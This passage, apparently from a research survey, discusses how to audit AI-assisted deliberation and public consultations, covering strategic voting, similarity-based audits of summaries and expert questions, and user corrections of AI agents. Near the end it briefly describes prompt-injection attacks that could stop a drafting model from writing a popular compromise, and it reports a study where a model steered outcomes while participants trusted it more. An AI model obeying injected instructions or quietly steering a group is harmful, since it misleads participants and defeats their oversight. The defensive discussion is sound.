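Participants can also vote strategically. Any 20 who coordinate can reject a slate by rating one of their own statements 6 and every statement on the slate 0. They gain little if the organisers then choose from the participants' statements, since a united group of that size already has a claim to one of the five places.

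The abortion study came closest to trying this check, because its judges rated two rival slates. But GPT-4o wrote both slates, and the judges were not the people who gave the original opinions.

An ordinary approval vote is easier but protects minorities less well. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a 2023 process in which the public votes on each policy and on the slate as a whole. In the example above, a slate could win 79 percent approval and still ignore the other 21 people.

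Asking people whether they trust the process is an even weaker check. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities with the help of a language model. Participants preferred these discussions, mainly describing them as more inclusive, but measures of equal participation had not improved. Participants also reported more trust in the conditions where the model steered the outcome.

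### Comparing the responses with the result

Researchers can audit the text without asking participants for anything more. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) audited 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and then put questions to experts. There is time for only a few questions, so the researchers checked whether those chosen left out any large group with a shared interest. They estimated how much a person would value each question from its similarity to the one that person had proposed.

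The questions that human moderators chose failed the audit in six of the 12 sessions. In one session, about chatbots, the 11 chosen questions left out a coalition of about 60 of the 293 people, more than twice the 27 needed for a complaint. Questions that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt passed in nine sessions on average. The researchers have since built the audit into a platform used in more than 50 countries. But the audit relies on the wording of the questions, and the researchers could not ask the original participants whether the estimates were right.

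*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used text similarity to audit a Canadian government consultation on AI. The government had processed the responses with several language models and human review. Mahajan compared 5,253 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summaries and counted a person as excluded if their response was unusually dissimilar to every summary sentence.

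The summaries excluded 16.9 percent of people on one topic and 15.3 percent on the other. These totals are not very informative, because the cut-off was one standard deviation below the average, and about 16 percent of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that point. The differences between groups are more informative. On trust in AI, 88 percent of the people who distrusted technology and its oversight fell below the cut-off, compared with none of those who wrote about building public trust.

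However, low similarity does not prove that a summary left something out. One of the six sentences on trust reported strong scepticism, and half the people who wanted transparency and regulation also counted as excluded, although the summary covered both subjects. The audit is most useful for finding responses that a person should read. It cannot show whether a model or a human editor caused an omission.

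### Correcting predictions and tracing changes

Organisers could show people the ratings a model predicted for them and let them correct mistakes. This could catch an error that affects a whole group, such as people who write in a dialect the model handles poorly. But reviewing predictions for 16 drafts is almost as much work as rating the drafts, and people may accept a wrong prediction that looks plausible. To reduce the work, organisers could ask each person to rate two or three drafts before seeing the predictions. With 100 people, this would give at least 200 ratings to compare with the predictions, enough to check roughly whether the model is less accurate for some large groups.

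People may not make corrections even when they can. On *Habermolt*, where AI agents deliberate for their users, people can edit the opinions and rankings that their agents submit. The platform also emails users weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have checked them. When users corrected their agent's profile, the change applied to later deliberations but not to the agent's earlier contributions.

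When a system merges small groups' statements in layers, publishing the intermediate statements can also expose manipulation. A group of ten people can quickly see whether their statement includes something none of them wrote. The thesis on prompt injection suggests a similar design for future research because it would at first confine an attack to a smaller group. This protection would depend on people reading the statements before the next merge.

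Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions it is based on. A reader could then spot a clause that has no source or comes from only one person's text. The links would be less help in finding omissions, since a missing point has no clause to link.

### Better statements that nobody wrote

A final vote can compare only the statements on the ballot. Suppose 30 of the 100 people would rate a certain compromise 6 but rate their assigned statements 4. If nobody has written the compromise, those 30 people cannot vote for it, and the slate may pass. Low ratings would show dissatisfaction, but not whether poor drafting or a lack of common ground caused it. The audit of questions for experts has the same limit, because it compares the chosen questions only with those that participants proposed.

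An attacker could use instructions that stop the model from drafting a popular compromise. This is harder to notice than promoting a bad statement, because participants can vote down a bad statement but have nothing to reject when a compromise was never drafted.

Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting people to write new statements after seeing the slate, or by having a second model draft alternatives. Each new statement could reveal a violation, but no list can include every statement someone might have written.
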